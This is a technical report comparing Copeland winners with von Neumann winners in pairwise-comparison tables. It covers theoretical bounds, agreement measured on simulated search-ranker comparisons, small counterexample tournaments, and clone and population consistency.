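Every option in the table, together with the options that beat it, holds at least half the von Neumann mass. For most options this is unsurprising, because many others beat them. A Copeland winner loses to the fewest options, so its group is as small as possible. If there are 100 options and the Copeland winner loses to two, those three hold at least half the mass, leaving at most half for the other 97. Zoghi and colleagues found in search-ranking data that the number of options that beat a Copeland winner is generally much smaller than the total, so the bound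 can be useful in practice.

When only one option beats a Copeland winner, we can work out the exact weights of both options. This also uses the fact that, in a tournament without a Condorcet winner, the sign version gives no option more than one third of the weight.

To see why, let b be an option with positive weight. Its conquerors hold (1 − w(b))/2, and so do the options that b beats. If the conquerors played only against one another, with their weights as probabilities, their results would average zero. So at least one conqueror with positive weight, say c, doesn't lose to the others on average. Against the whole draw, c gains w(b) from beating b and loses nothing against its fellow conquerors. At worst it loses to everything that b beats, which costs it (1 − w(b))/2. But c can't beat the draw, so

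w(b) ≤ (1 − w(b))/2,

which gives w(b) ≤ 1/3.

Now suppose that a loses only to b. Then b alone must hold a weight of at least (1 − w(a))/2. Neither a nor b can hold more than one third, so w(a) must be exactly one third. The weight of b is then also one third, and the remaining third goes to options that beat b.

So if the lowest Copeland loss in a tournament is zero or one, every Copeland winner is in the sign version's support. A winner with no losses has all the mass, and a winner with one loss has a third. In the five-option table above, c and d lose once each and get a third each, and b, which loses twice, also gets a third. The guarantee fails when the lowest loss is two. In the tournament on p to u in the first section, the Copeland winner s loses twice and has no mass.

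### How many options can score highly

A low Copeland loss is also rare. Zoghi and colleagues prove that at most 2d + 1 options can have a Copeland loss of d or less. If n options do, there are n(n − 1)/2 comparisons among them, and one option loses each comparison. No option loses more than d of them, so n(n − 1)/2 ≤ nd, and n ≤ 2d + 1.

At most three options can therefore have one loss or none, and at most five can have two or fewer. In a list ordered from fewest losses to most, the option in position i has at least (i − 1)/2 losses. Zoghi and colleagues needed the lemma for an algorithm that finds Copeland winners from noisy comparisons. Options with nearly the best score take the most comparisons to tell apart from the winners, and the lemma limits how many such options there can be.

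The lemma is only about Copeland losses, so it holds whichever version of the von Neumann winner one computes. However, it means that low-loss agreement requires a high threshold when the support is large, because if every supported option has at most d losses, the support can have at most 2d + 1 options. For instance, if a von Neumann winner has nine options in its support, at least one of them loses to four or more others.

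Small supports help in another way too. Suppose that the sign version spreads its weight evenly over 2m + 1 options. Each of them beats m of the others and loses to m. An option outside the support has to lose to the draw, so at least m + 1 of the supported options beat it. Counting the wins inside the support and those over the K − 2m − 1 outsiders, the average Copeland score of the supported options is at least

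m + (K − 2m − 1)(m + 1)/(2m + 1).

For a support of three options, m is 1. Dividing by K − 1 gives an average normalised score of at least

2/3 − 1/(3(K − 1)).

In a tournament, a three-option support is always a cycle, so each of its options holds a third of the mass. The lower bound on the average share of opponents these options beat is 0.58 when there are five options in total and 0.65 when there are twenty, and it approaches two thirds as the total, K, grows. For large K, at least one of the three must therefore beat roughly two thirds of its opponents. For evenly weighted supports of five and nine options, the limits are 3/5 and 5/9. The limits fall towards one half as the support grows, where they add nothing to the general inequality.

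The margin version lacks this property even for three options. In the six-option table, a beats two of the three supported options but is outside the support because it loses heavily to the third.

### Bounds that allow for margins

Some of these results still hold in the margin version if the margins are not too unequal. Let ρ be the largest margin in the table divided by the smallest, so that ρ = 1 when all margins are equal.

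Take an option a again. Each conqueror contributes at most its weight times the largest margin to the draw's result against a. Each option that a beats takes away at least its weight times the smallest margin. For the result not to be negative, we need

ρ L(a) ≥ 1 − w(a) − L(a),

so

L(a) ≥ (1 − w(a))/(1 + ρ).

Option a and its conquerors together hold at least 1/(1 + ρ) of the mass. Now add up L(a) over all the options. Each option's weight appears in the sum once for every option that it beats, so the total is the expected Copeland score:

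Σₐ w(a) s(a) ≥ (K − 1)/(1 + ρ).

The factor of one half in the sign version becomes 1/(1 + ρ). The guarantee falls to one third if the largest margin is twice the smallest, and to one tenth if the largest margin is nine times the smallest, as in the six-option table.

Real tables can have far more unequal margins. Zoghi and colleagues compared 136 features for ranking search results and found that the square of one gap used in their analysis was 1,419 times the square of the smallest gap. That gap was therefore about 38 times the smallest, and ρ must be at least that large. For that table, the inequality guarantees at most 2.6% of the mass. If the margin version agrees well with Copeland's rule on such data, this inequality doesn't explain why.

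Replacing ρ with a's largest losing margin divided by its smallest winning margin improves the bound on conquerors. In the 20-voter cycle, a beats b by 0.8 and loses to c by 0.1, so the ratio is 1/8. With w(a) = 10%, the bound requires c to have at least 0.9/(9/8) = 80%, which is exactly its weight. If a Copeland winner wins by wide margins and loses narrowly, its conquerors must therefore have a larger share of the mass than in the sign version, because the draw needs more weight on them to offset the Copeland winner's wins.

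### The Copeland measure

Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton compared several rules with Copeland's in *The Copeland measure of Condorcet choice functions* (1995). They assign each rule a number that reflects how closely its choices match the highest Copeland scores. Airiau (2009), in *Introduction to Tournaments*, a set of lecture slides, lists these values:

| Rule | Copeland value |
|---|---|
| Copeland winners | 1 |
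| Top cycle | 1 |
| Uncovered set | 1 |
| Minimal covering set | 1/2 |
| Bipartisan set (support of the sign version) | 1/2 |
| Slater's rule | 1/2 |
| Banks set | at most 1/3 |

Slater's rule picks the options that come first in the rankings that contradict the fewest pairwise results. The Banks set contains the options that come first in a chain where each option beats every later one, and where no other option can be added without breaking that order.

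The slides don't define the value, but a closely related measure suggests how to read it. Le Breton and Truchon's *A Borda Measure for Social Choice Functions* divides the best Borda score among the options a rule chooses by the Borda winner's score, then takes the lowest ratio over all possible electorates. If the Copeland measure does the same with Copeland scores, the top cycle and the uncovered set must have a value of 1, as they do in the table, because they always contain a Copeland winner.

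On this reading, the averaging inequality proves that the bipartisan set's value is at least one half. The expected score of a supported option is at least (K − 1)/2, so some supported option scores at least that much. No option can score more than K − 1, and without a Condorcet winner the highest possible score is K − 2. The ratio is therefore always strictly above one half, so it can approach the value in the table but never reach it. The same bound holds for the minimal covering set because it contains the bipartisan set.

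When K is large and the support has three options, the ratio stays near two thirds or above, so tournaments with a ratio close to one half must have larger supports. A ratio near one half would mean that the Copeland winner beats almost every other option, while even the best option in the support beats only about half of the others.

The measure describes only the highest-scoring option in the support, which may have very little of the mass. The bound on conquerors concerns mass, but it doesn't require the conquerors to have high scores. Suppose p beats everything except q, and q beats only p. Then p and q each get exactly one third of the mass in the sign version. In the five-option tournament above, the other third was spread over x, y and z, but any number of options could take their place. With 100 options, p would have 98 wins and q would have one, but they would still have equal mass.

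## Measured agreement on search-ranking data

The inequalities in the previous section allow the two kinds of winner to differ, especially when the margins are very unequal. Two papers from 2015 measured how often they differed on one collection of data comparing methods of ranking search results. Dudík and colleagues sampled more than a million tables, and in over 99.9% of them the von Neumann winner's support contained at least one Copeland winner. Zoghi and colleagues give the figure as 99.94%, and they found every Copeland winner in the support in 94.2% of tables. However, all the tables are parts of one large table, and many have a Condorcet winner, which guarantees agreement.

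### Building the comparison matrix

A ranker is a function that orders documents by their relevance to a search query. The rankers in both papers come from the Microsoft Learning to Rank (MSLR) dataset, which covers 31,531 queries and about 3.8 million web addresses. Expert annotators graded each document's relevance to its query from 0 (completely irrelevant) to 4 (highly relevant). The dataset has 136 numerical features for each query-document pair, such as PageRank, which measures a page's importance from the links to it. Each feature serves as a ranker by itself, so there are 136 options.

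To compare two rankers, one picks a query at random, merges their two lists of documents into one and uses the clicks on the merged list to decide which ranker did better. The clicks in these studies were simulations. Zoghi (2017), in *Dueling Bandits for Online Ranker Evaluation*, explains that he had no access to real users in an academic setting, so a program generated clicks from the annotators' grades. He describes three models of how a user behaves:

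- The perfect model inspects every document and clicks on each with a probability proportional to its relevance.
- The navigational model looks for something specific and tends to stop at the first relevant document.
- The informational model gathers material on a broad topic, and tends to read on even after finding a highly relevant document.

Both papers use the informational model. Zoghi and colleagues simulated 400,000 comparisons for each of the 9,180 pairs of rankers, about 3.7 billion in total, so the standard error of each estimated probability is at most 0.0008. They then treated the estimates as the true probabilities and drew 10,000 random subsets of rankers for each size K from 1 to 136.

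The two papers share an author, a dataset, a click model and a sampling method, and Zoghi's thesis reprints the second paper's overlap figures. It is therefore safest to count all three sources as one measurement, which concerns the margin version of the von Neumann winner.

### Overlap with Borda and Random Walk winners

Zoghi and colleagues also looked at two other kinds of winner, both of which take margins into account. The Borda winner is the option with the best chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent.

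The Random Walk winner comes from an imaginary walk among the options. Let p(a,b) be the probability that a beats b, with p(b,b) = 1/2. From option b, the walker's next step leads to a with probability

p(a,b) / Σ_c p(c,b),

so the walker tends to move to options that beat the current one. (It may also stay where it is.) In the long run the walker spends a fixed share of its time at each option, and the option with the largest share is the Random Walk winner. A win over an option that the walker visits often counts for more than a win over one that it rarely visits. Neither the Borda winner nor the Random Walk winner has to be the Condorcet winner when there is one.

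Two kinds of winner overlap if they have at least one option in common. For the von Neumann winner, Zoghi and colleagues used the support. They found overlap in these percentages of tables:

| Pair of winners | Overlap (% of tables) |
|---|---|
| Copeland and von Neumann | 99.94 |
| Borda and Random Walk | 94.81 |
| von Neumann and Random Walk | 82.11 |
| von Neumann and Borda | 77.66 |
| Copeland and Random Walk | 56.15 |
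| Copeland and Borda | 51.49 |

The von Neumann support contains the Borda winner much more often than the set of Copeland winners does. The support is often the larger set, which gives it more chances to include any given option.

One small table shows how all four can coincide. Zoghi and colleagues picked five of the rankers so that there would be no Condorcet winner, and *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (2016) prints the probabilities that the ranker in each row beats the one in each column:

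| | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.500 | 0.484 | 0.519 | 0.529 | 0.518 |
| r2 | 0.516 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.530 | 0.539 |
| r3 | 0.481 | 0.519 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.512 |
| r4 | 0.471 | 0.470 | 0.496 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| r5 | 0.482 | 0.461 | 0.488 | 0.497 | 0.500 |

Here r1 beats r3, r3 beats r2, and r2 beats r1, while all three beat r4 and r5. With three wins each, r1, r2 and r3 are the Copeland winners. The margins in the cycle are 0.038, 0.038 and 0.032, so the cycle formula gives r1 and r2 a probability of about 35% each and r3 about 30%. The narrowest win in the cycle is 51.6% to 48.4%, which is 20 standard errors from a tie, so the cycle isn't due to sampling error.

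The Borda winner and the Random Walk winner are both r2. The five rankers are so closely matched that, in the long run, the walker spends between 19.4% and 20.5% of its time on each. Wins over different opponents therefore count almost equally, as they do for the Borda winner. Close matches like these may be one reason the Borda and Random Walk winners overlap in 94.81% of the tables.

### Tables without a Condorcet winner

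The two rules can disagree only on tables without a Condorcet winner. Both papers plot how often a random subset of the rankers has a Condorcet winner. The share falls rapidly as the number of rankers grows, and the full set of 136 rankers has no Condorcet winner.

The overlap figures also set a minimum for how many tables lacked one. If a table has a Condorcet winner, the set of Copeland winners and the von Neumann support are identical, so either both contain the Borda winner or neither does. But the support contained the Borda winner in 77.66% of tables, and the set of Copeland winners did so in only 51.49%. The difference, 26.17% of all tables, can only come from tables without a Condorcet winner. (The Random Walk figures give almost the same minimum, 25.96%.)

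The two methods always agree when a table has a Condorcet winner, so we can bound the failure rate among the tables without one. The support missed every Copeland winner in 0.06% of all tables, or roughly 800, none of which can have had a Condorcet winner. Since at least 26.17% of tables had no Condorcet winner, the failure rate among those tables is at most 0.06/26.17, or about 0.23%. A stricter test requires the support to contain every Copeland winner. It failed in 5.8% of all tables, so its failure rate among tables without a Condorcet winner is at most 5.8/26.17, or about 22%.

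Among tables without a Condorcet winner, where agreement isn't automatic, the von Neumann winner's support contained some Copeland winner at least 99.7% of the time. It contained all of them at least 77% of the time, compared with 94.2% across all tables. The 99.7% and 77% figures are minimums because more than 26.17% of the tables may have lacked a Condorcet winner. If half of all tables lacked one, for example, the figures would be about 99.9% and 88%.

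Dudík and colleagues show in a plot that agreement on all the Copeland winners also depends on the number of rankers. The pooled figure of 94.2% weights every size equally, so half the weight falls on subsets of more than 68 rankers. Someone choosing among five or ten options would learn more from the results for subsets of five or ten rankers.

### Small supports and low losses

In theory, a von Neumann winner can spread its probability over every option. Dudík and colleagues examined more than a million tables and found no winner that gave positive probability to more than five options. Fewer than 0.03% used five, and the vast majority used one or three. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey, describes a later algorithm by Balsubramani and co-authors that learns faster when the winner uses few options.

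Without ties, the support contains only one option exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. At least 26.17% of tables had no Condorcet winner and fewer than 0.03% of all tables had a support of five, so at least 99.8% of the tables without a Condorcet winner had a support of three. With no ties, those three options always form a cycle, because each has to tie with the draw and so must beat one of the other two and lose to the other.

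Small supports make it harder to include every Copeland winner. The plots in Zoghi's thesis show between one and six Copeland winners per table, each with at most three losses. A support of three can't include four or more Copeland winners, so a table with four or five could pass the stricter test only if it was one of the very few with a support of five. Tables with six always failed. Some of the 5.8% of failures are therefore due to ties for the highest Copeland score, which don't necessarily mean the two rules favour very different options.

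Dudík and colleagues also checked whether the supported options lose many comparisons. For each table, they took the largest Copeland loss in the support, and they plotted the distribution of these values for each number of rankers. This test is demanding because a single supported option with many losses would produce a large value even if its weight were tiny. They conclude that supported options tend to have high Copeland scores in practice. The previous section's guarantee for supports of three covers only the sign version, so the low losses are a finding about these data. In the same paper, they also construct a five-option table in which the only Copeland winner is outside the support.

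### How much mass the Copeland winners had

Neither paper reports how much probability the von Neumann winner assigned to the Copeland winners. Overlap requires only that at least one Copeland winner have a probability above zero, so a table in which that probability is 1% counts the same as one in which it is 100%.

The Borda figures show that the Copeland winners often didn't have all the weight in the von Neumann winner. In at least 26.17% of tables, the Borda winner was in the von Neumann winner's support but wasn't a Copeland winner. In those tables, a draw from the von Neumann winner would sometimes have chosen an option that Copeland's rule rejects.

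If the papers had used the sign version, the small supports would settle more of the question. Each option in a support of three would have a weight of one third, so any overlap would give the Copeland winners at least a third of the mass. In the margin version, the cycle formula guarantees less. If the largest margin in the cycle is ρ times the smallest, each weight is at least

1/(1 + 2ρ).

In the five-ranker table, ρ is about 1.2, so each supported option has a probability of at least about 30%. But the range of margins in the full matrix allows the margins in a cycle to differ by a factor of 38, and a supported option could then have a probability of little more than 1%.

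*Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* has two larger examples, drawn at random from the same 136 rankers after removing those that were almost exactly tied. It lists the Copeland scores, which are enough to work out much of the von Neumann winner.

In the first example, three of the 16 rankers have 14 wins and one loss each. The three comparisons among them account for all three losses, so they form a cycle and beat every other ranker. Together they have all the probability mass in both versions.

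In the second example, two of the 32 rankers, x and y, have 30 wins and one loss each. Ranker x beats y and loses only to a third ranker, z. Since y loses only to x, it beats z, which completes a cycle. As the previous section showed, an option with a single loss has one third of the mass in the sign version, and so does the option that beats it. So x, y and z have a third each, and the Copeland winners, x and y, have two thirds in total.

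A draw that picks z also gets a ranker with only one or two fewer wins, out of 31, than the Copeland winners. The five highest scores in that example are 30, 30, 29, 28 and 28, and the other 27 rankers have the scores 0 to 26, one each. Those 27 scores add up to 351, which is the number of comparisons among the 27 rankers, so none of them beats any of the top five. Since z beats x, it must be one of the top five and have 28 or 29 wins.

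The margin version may divide the probability differently, but it too can use only the top five rankers. It must give some probability to x, the only ranker that beats y. Without x, the draw would either lose to y or consist entirely of y, which loses to x. These examples suggest that when the Copeland winners don't receive all the probability, the rest may go to options with nearly as many wins. But neither table has a Condorcet winner, and two tables are too few to establish how common this is.

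### A million subsets of one matrix

All the tables come from the same 9,180 estimated probabilities, and the large ones share most of their rankers. Two random subsets of 100 rankers have about 74 in common on average. There are only 136 different subsets of 135 rankers, so 10,000 draws produce each one about 74 times on average. Zoghi and colleagues note that the sampled tables increasingly resemble the full one as K approaches 136.

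An invented example shows how much one cycle could contribute. Suppose that three rankers in a cycle beat the other 133, and that there are no cycles among those 133. A subset of K rankers would then lack a Condorcet winner only if it included all three, which happens with probability

K(K − 1)(K − 2) / (136 × 135 × 134).

The chance that a sampled table of K options includes all three is 12% for K = 68 and 39% for K = 100. Averaged over all sizes from 1 to 136, it is 25%, which corresponds to about 340,000 of the sampled tables. These tables would all have the same three options in the support and the same three Copeland winners, so they would repeat one successful test of agreement hundreds of thousands of times.

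The actual matrix must be more complicated, because in this invented one the support never contains an option that isn't a Copeland winner. But the example shows why the number of tables is little guide to how well the result would carry over to other data. The 99.94% is a precise estimate for random subsets of these 136 rankers. Measuring how much agreement varies between collections of rankers would require more collections.

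Agreement also depends on the click model. Zoghi and colleagues report that the full matrix has a Condorcet winner if the clicks come from the perfect or the navigational model instead. Every subset that includes this ranker would then have a Condorcet winner, so with the same sampling method, the two ways of choosing would be guaranteed to agree in at least half of the tables. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) drew subsets of 16 and 64 rankers from a matrix based on navigational clicks and left out those without a Condorcet winner, which it describes as relatively few.

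Zoghi and colleagues suggest that cycles are more common under the informational model because its simulated users look at more of the list. Zoghi's thesis adds that the extra clicks make comparisons noisier and shrink the margins by which the best ranker wins. Dudík and colleagues prefer the informational model because they consider it more realistic than the perfect one, whose users examine every document. It is also the harder test of agreement, since fewer of its tables have a Condorcet winner. But the click model affects who wins some comparisons and by how much, so the rate of agreement in tables without a Condorcet winner could be higher or lower with real users.

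## Comparison tables on which the two winners differ

In fewer than 0.1% of tables in the search-ranking data, the von Neumann winner's support contained no Copeland winner. Such tables are still easy to construct, and some are small enough to check by hand. The smallest ones require unequal margins. If only wins and losses count, a table needs at least eight options for the support to contain no Copeland winner.

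### Four options

In this table, a always beats b, and every other comparison has a margin of 0.2:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| b | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| c | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| d | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Options a and b are the Copeland winners with two wins each, while c and d have one each. The margin version of the von Neumann winner gives a, c and d a probability of one third each. Since a beats c, c beats d and d beats a by equal margins, a random draw from the three ties with each of them. The draw's average margin against b is (1 − 0.2 − 0.2)/3 = 0.2, so b loses to it and gets zero probability. This solution is unique because multiplying the table by 5 turns every entry off the diagonal into an odd integer.

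So b has no weight and c has a third, although b beats c and has more wins. This happens because a beats b by a large margin. If that margin is m and the others stay at 0.2, the even draw from a, c and d beats b only when m is above 0.4. When m is below 0.4, b replaces c in the support, and the weights of a, b and d are in the ratio 0.2 : 0.2 : m. At m = 0.2, all the margins are equal and a, b and d have a third each, as in the sign version. The Copeland scores are the same for every positive m.

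One of the two Copeland winners, a, is still in the support. With four options and no ties, at least one Copeland winner always is. Suppose there is no Condorcet winner. Then no option has more than two wins. The six comparisons produce six wins, and if only one option had two, the total would be at most 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. So there are at least two Copeland winners and at most two other options. A von Neumann winner can't put all its weight on those others. If it put all its weight on one option, it would lose to whatever beats that option. If it split its weight between two, whichever of them beats the other would also beat the draw.

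This argument holds for both versions. With three options and no Condorcet winner, the options form a cycle and all three are Copeland winners. So without ties, the support can exclude every Copeland winner only if there are at least five options.

### Five options

Dudík and colleagues give a five-option table on which it does:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.95 |
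| b | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| d | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| e | 0.95 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Option d is the only Copeland winner, with three wins. Options a, b and c have two each, and e has one. But a, b and c beat one another in a cycle with equal margins of 0.5, and picking one of the three with equal probability beats both d and e on average. The average margin is (0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2)/3, or about 0.033, against d, and (−0.95 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.017, against e. The von Neumann winner therefore assigns probability 1/3 to each of a, b and c, and 0 to d.

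Two rules that take margins into account also choose d. It is the Borda winner, with an average winning probability of 54% (counting a comparison with itself as 50%), just ahead of b and c at 53%. It is also the Random Walk winner, with the walker spending 21.7% of its time at d and 21.2% at b. Much of d's Borda score comes from its largest win, which is over e. That win doesn't help d against the von Neumann winner, which gives e zero probability. Against a, b and c alone, d has two narrow wins and one larger loss.

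The disagreement depends entirely on the size of the margins. Option d loses only to a, and as shown earlier, a Copeland winner with a single defeat always gets one third of the weight in the sign version. The other two thirds go to a and c. In the margin version, d is only just outside the support. If it lost to a by 0.39 instead of 0.5, it would beat the even draw from a, b and c, and every von Neumann winner would have to give it some weight.

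### When only wins and losses count

*Bounds on the disparity and separation of tournament solutions* (Brandt, Dau and Seedig, 2015) defines two numbers for comparing rules that choose from tournaments. The disparity index is the size of the smallest tournament on which two rules choose different sets. The separation index is the size of the smallest tournament on which the two sets have no option in common. *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions* (Seedig, 2015) describes the computer search behind these results. The search covered every tournament with up to ten options, about ten million if tournaments that differ only in the options' names count as one.

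The bipartisan set is the support of the sign version. For Copeland's rule and the bipartisan set, the disparity index is 4. The four-option table above illustrates this if one ignores its margins, since the Copeland winners are a and b and the bipartisan set is a, b and d. The separation index is 8, so with seven options or fewer, the bipartisan set always includes at least one Copeland winner.

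Some other rules need fewer options than this to have no winner in common with Copeland's rule, and some need more. According to Seedig, Slater's rule needs six and the Banks set needs thirteen. The uncovered set always has a winner in common with Copeland's rule, because it contains every Copeland winner.

Seedig gives an eight-option tournament in which b is the only Copeland winner and the bipartisan set consists of a, c, d, e and f. Here is a tournament with those properties:

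| Option | Beats | Copeland score | Weight, sign version |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, d, e | 4 | 1/3 |
| b | c, d, e, g, h | 5 | 0 |
| c | d, f, g, h | 4 | 1/9 |
| d | e, f, g, h | 4 | 1/9 |
| e | c, f, g, h | 4 | 1/9 |
| f | a, b, g, h | 4 | 1/3 |
| g | a, h | 2 | 0 |
| h | a | 1 | 0 |

Option b loses only to a and f, but those two have two thirds of the weight. Three of b's five wins are over c, d and e, which together have the remaining third, and the other two are over options with no weight. So b loses to the draw by 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

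Those three wins are also nearly identical, because options c, d and e all lose to a and b and all beat f, g and h. If the table included only one of them, b would have three wins instead of five, and f, still with four, would be the only Copeland winner. Option f would also have a third of the weight, so the two rules would agree.

### Nine options, then ninety-nine

The two sets can also be disjoint without any such near-copies. Take three options in a cycle, where x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Add an option b and five others, o1 to o5, with these results:

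| Option | Beats | Copeland score | Weight, sign version |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | x, o1, o2, o3, o4, o5 | 6 | 0 |
| x | y, o2, o3, o4, o5 | 5 | 1/3 |
| y | z, b, o1, o4, o5 | 5 | 1/3 |
| z | x, b, o1, o2, o3 | 5 | 1/3 |
| o1 | x, o2, o3 | 3 | 0 |
| o2 | y, o3, o4 | 3 | 0 |
| o3 | y, o4, o5 | 3 | 0 |
| o4 | z, o5, o1 | 3 | 0 |
| o5 | z, o1, o2 | 3 | 0 |

Each of the six options outside the cycle beats exactly one of x, y and z and loses to the other two. An even draw from the cycle therefore beats each of the six by an average of 1/3. Option b is the only Copeland winner and has no weight in the von Neumann winner, but its Copeland score is only one higher than those of x, y and z.

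The gap can be much wider in a larger table, such as one with the same cycle and 96 options outside it. Each of the 96 again beats exactly one member of the cycle, with 32 beating x, 32 beating y and 32 beating z. The 96 are also ranked in a strict order, and each beats all those below it.

The sign version still gives x, y and z a third each, for the same reason as before. Each of them beats one other member of the cycle and 64 of the outsiders, for a score of 65. The top outsider beats the other 95 outsiders and one member of the cycle, so it scores 96 out of 98. Each outsider after that scores one less than the one above it. The first 31 outsiders all score more than 65, so nearly a third of the alternatives have a higher Copeland score than any in the support.

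In the sign version, a three-option support can't do worse than this, because the earlier bound requires its members to beat, on average, at least 2/3 − 1/(3 × 98) = 65/98 of their opponents.

The members of the cycle can have even lower scores when the margins are unequal. Suppose each of the 96 outsiders beats two members of the cycle by 0.1 and loses to the third by 0.3, with these defeats spread evenly over x, y and z. If the margins within the cycle are equal, picking one of its members at random with equal probability beats every outsider by an average of (0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1)/3, or about 0.033. Each member of the cycle has only 33 wins, and 64 outsiders have more. The margin version gives no weight even to the top outsider, which has 97 wins and one defeat.

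In the 99-option tournament, the better choice depends on the opponent. If the stronger option always wins, the top outsider wins 98% of the time against an opponent picked at random from the other 98, while a random draw from x, y and z wins 66% of the time. But a rival who knows that the choice is the top outsider can win every time by naming one of the two options that beat it. Against the random draw, no rival can expect to win more often than it loses. A high Copeland score means good results against the field as a whole, including its many weak members, while the von Neumann winner guards against the most difficult opponent.

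### Duplicates

Copeland's rule is sensitive to which options happen to be in the table. Dudík and colleagues illustrate this by duplicating one member of a cycle. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and add an exact copy of a, called a′. It ties with a, beats b and loses to c. These are the scores under the three ways of treating ties that they consider:

| Option | Wins only | Wins plus ties | Wins minus losses |
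|---|---|---|---|
| a and a′ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before the duplication, all three options were Copeland winners. Afterwards c wins alone if one counts wins only or wins minus losses, and shares the win with a and a′ if ties count as much as wins. Option b is out in every case, because it now has two defeats where it had one. (The example in the paper also includes further options that lose to all of these. They add equally to every score in the table, so they don't affect the result.)

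The von Neumann winner still gives b and c a third each. The remaining third can go to a and a′ in any proportion, since picking a′ does exactly as well as picking a.

Duplicates can also help a particular option. In the five-option table of Dudík and colleagues, c beats a but d loses to it. Adding two exact copies of a would raise c from two wins to four and leave d with three. c would then replace d as the only Copeland winner, even though the copies add no information about c or d.

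How much this matters depends on where the options come from. Dudík and colleagues want to choose among policies, or rules for what to do in each situation, and a large collection may contain many policies that behave identically. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) mentions votes on drafts of a text, where anyone can submit a near-duplicate, and rankings of language models, where a developer can enter two slightly different versions of one model.

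Another example starts from the 1934 election for governor of Oregon. Peter Zimmerman, who had narrowly lost the Republican primary, ran as an independent and got 95,519 votes. The official Republican candidate got 86,923, and the Democrat won with 116,677. Zimmerman and the Republican were similar candidates and took votes from each other. Under Copeland's rule, similar candidates don't split votes, but their presence can still decide which of the other candidates win.

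An example with twelve voters, which Berker and colleagues use to compare other voting rules, shows how this works when the similar candidates don't tie exactly:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a1, a2, b, c |
| 2 | a2, a1, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a2, a1 |
| 3 | c, a2, a1, b |

Every voter ranks a1 and a2 next to each other, and nine of the twelve prefer a2 to a1. Each of the two beats b by 8 votes to 4. Candidate b beats c by 9 to 3, and c beats both a1 and a2 by 7 to 5.

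If only one of a1 and a2 stands, the three candidates form a cycle and all are Copeland winners. If both stand, a2 and c have two wins each and b has only one, so b is no longer a Copeland winner, although no voter has changed their mind about b. The margin version gives b a probability of 1/6 and c a probability of 1/3 in either case. The remaining 1/2 goes to a2 if both a1 and a2 stand, and otherwise to whichever of them stands.

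Social choice theorists call a group like a1 and a2 a set of clones. Independence of clones, which Tideman introduced in 1987, requires that adding or removing a clone not change whether the group contains a winner or whether any candidate outside it wins. Composition-consistency is stricter. If a group of clones contains a winner, the rule must also choose the same members of the group that it would choose if only the group were standing.

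Berker and colleagues prove that composition-consistency implies independence of clones, and use the twelve-voter example to show that independence of clones does not imply composition-consistency. The single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, is independent of clones. But in this example it elects a1, even though a2 would beat a1 by 9 votes to 3 if they were the only candidates.

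Copeland's rule fails both tests, as the exclusion of b shows, but the von Neumann winner passes both. We can construct it by treating the group as a single option, finding the von Neumann winner of that smaller table, and then dividing the group's probability according to the von Neumann winner of the group on its own. Against an option outside the group, this draw does just as well as the smaller table's winner does. Against a member of the group, the draws from outside the group and those from inside it each tie or win on average, so in either case no option beats the draw.

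Clones of this kind explain even the smallest disagreement between the two rules in the sign version. In the four-option tournament, b and c both lose to a and beat d. Counting b and c as a single option leaves a three-option cycle, so a composition-consistent rule has to choose a, d and the better of b and c, as the bipartisan set does. Copeland's rule leaves out d because b gets an extra point for beating c, and a gets two points for beating b and c. Brandt and colleagues note this in showing that Copeland's rule isn't composition-consistent.

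### Arguments for the von Neumann winner

Dudík and colleagues think the von Neumann winner is a more natural generalisation of the Condorcet winner than the Copeland winner is. Their two reasons are that the von Neumann winner is stable under duplication and that nothing beats it, whereas an option that isn't a Copeland winner can beat every Copeland winner, both individually and as a group. In the eight-option tournament, for example, both a and f beat the Copeland winner.

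This second reason is strongest when the choice recurs. A search engine can make a fresh draw for every user, and over many users no single competing ranking will win more comparisons against those draws than it loses. A committee that draws once and must keep the result is in the same position as one that chose a Copeland winner. Unless there is a Condorcet winner, some other option beats the one it gets.

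Brandl and colleagues base their case on composition-consistency and population-consistency, which is their name for the requirement about merging two electorates given at the start of this report.

Copeland's rule violates population-consistency as well. Suppose that in one town two voters rank the options a, c, b, two rank them c, b, a, and two rank them b, a, c. Each option beats one other by 4 votes to 2, so all three are Copeland winners. In a second town, two voters rank them a, b, c and one ranks them b, c, a, so a beats both of the others. Thus a wins in both towns, but when all nine voters are combined, b beats both a and c by 5 votes to 4 and is the only Copeland winner.

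The margin version satisfies population-consistency because margins add. If a draw doesn't lose to b in either electorate, its average margin against b is at least zero in both. Its margin in the combined electorate is a weighted average of these two, so it is also at least zero. Signs don't add in this way, so the argument doesn't apply to the sign version. In the two-town example, the first town accepts only the even draw and the second accepts only a. Because they have no outcome in common, population-consistency doesn't restrict the combined outcome.

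Brandl and colleagues prove that no rule that returns sets of options can meet both requirements if an arbitrarily small change in the voters' preferences can always break its ties. Their result that only the margin version meets both therefore depends on allowing lotteries. Even a small change to the margin version can violate one of the requirements. For example, cubing the margins first preserves composition-consistency but violates population-consistency when there are four or more options.

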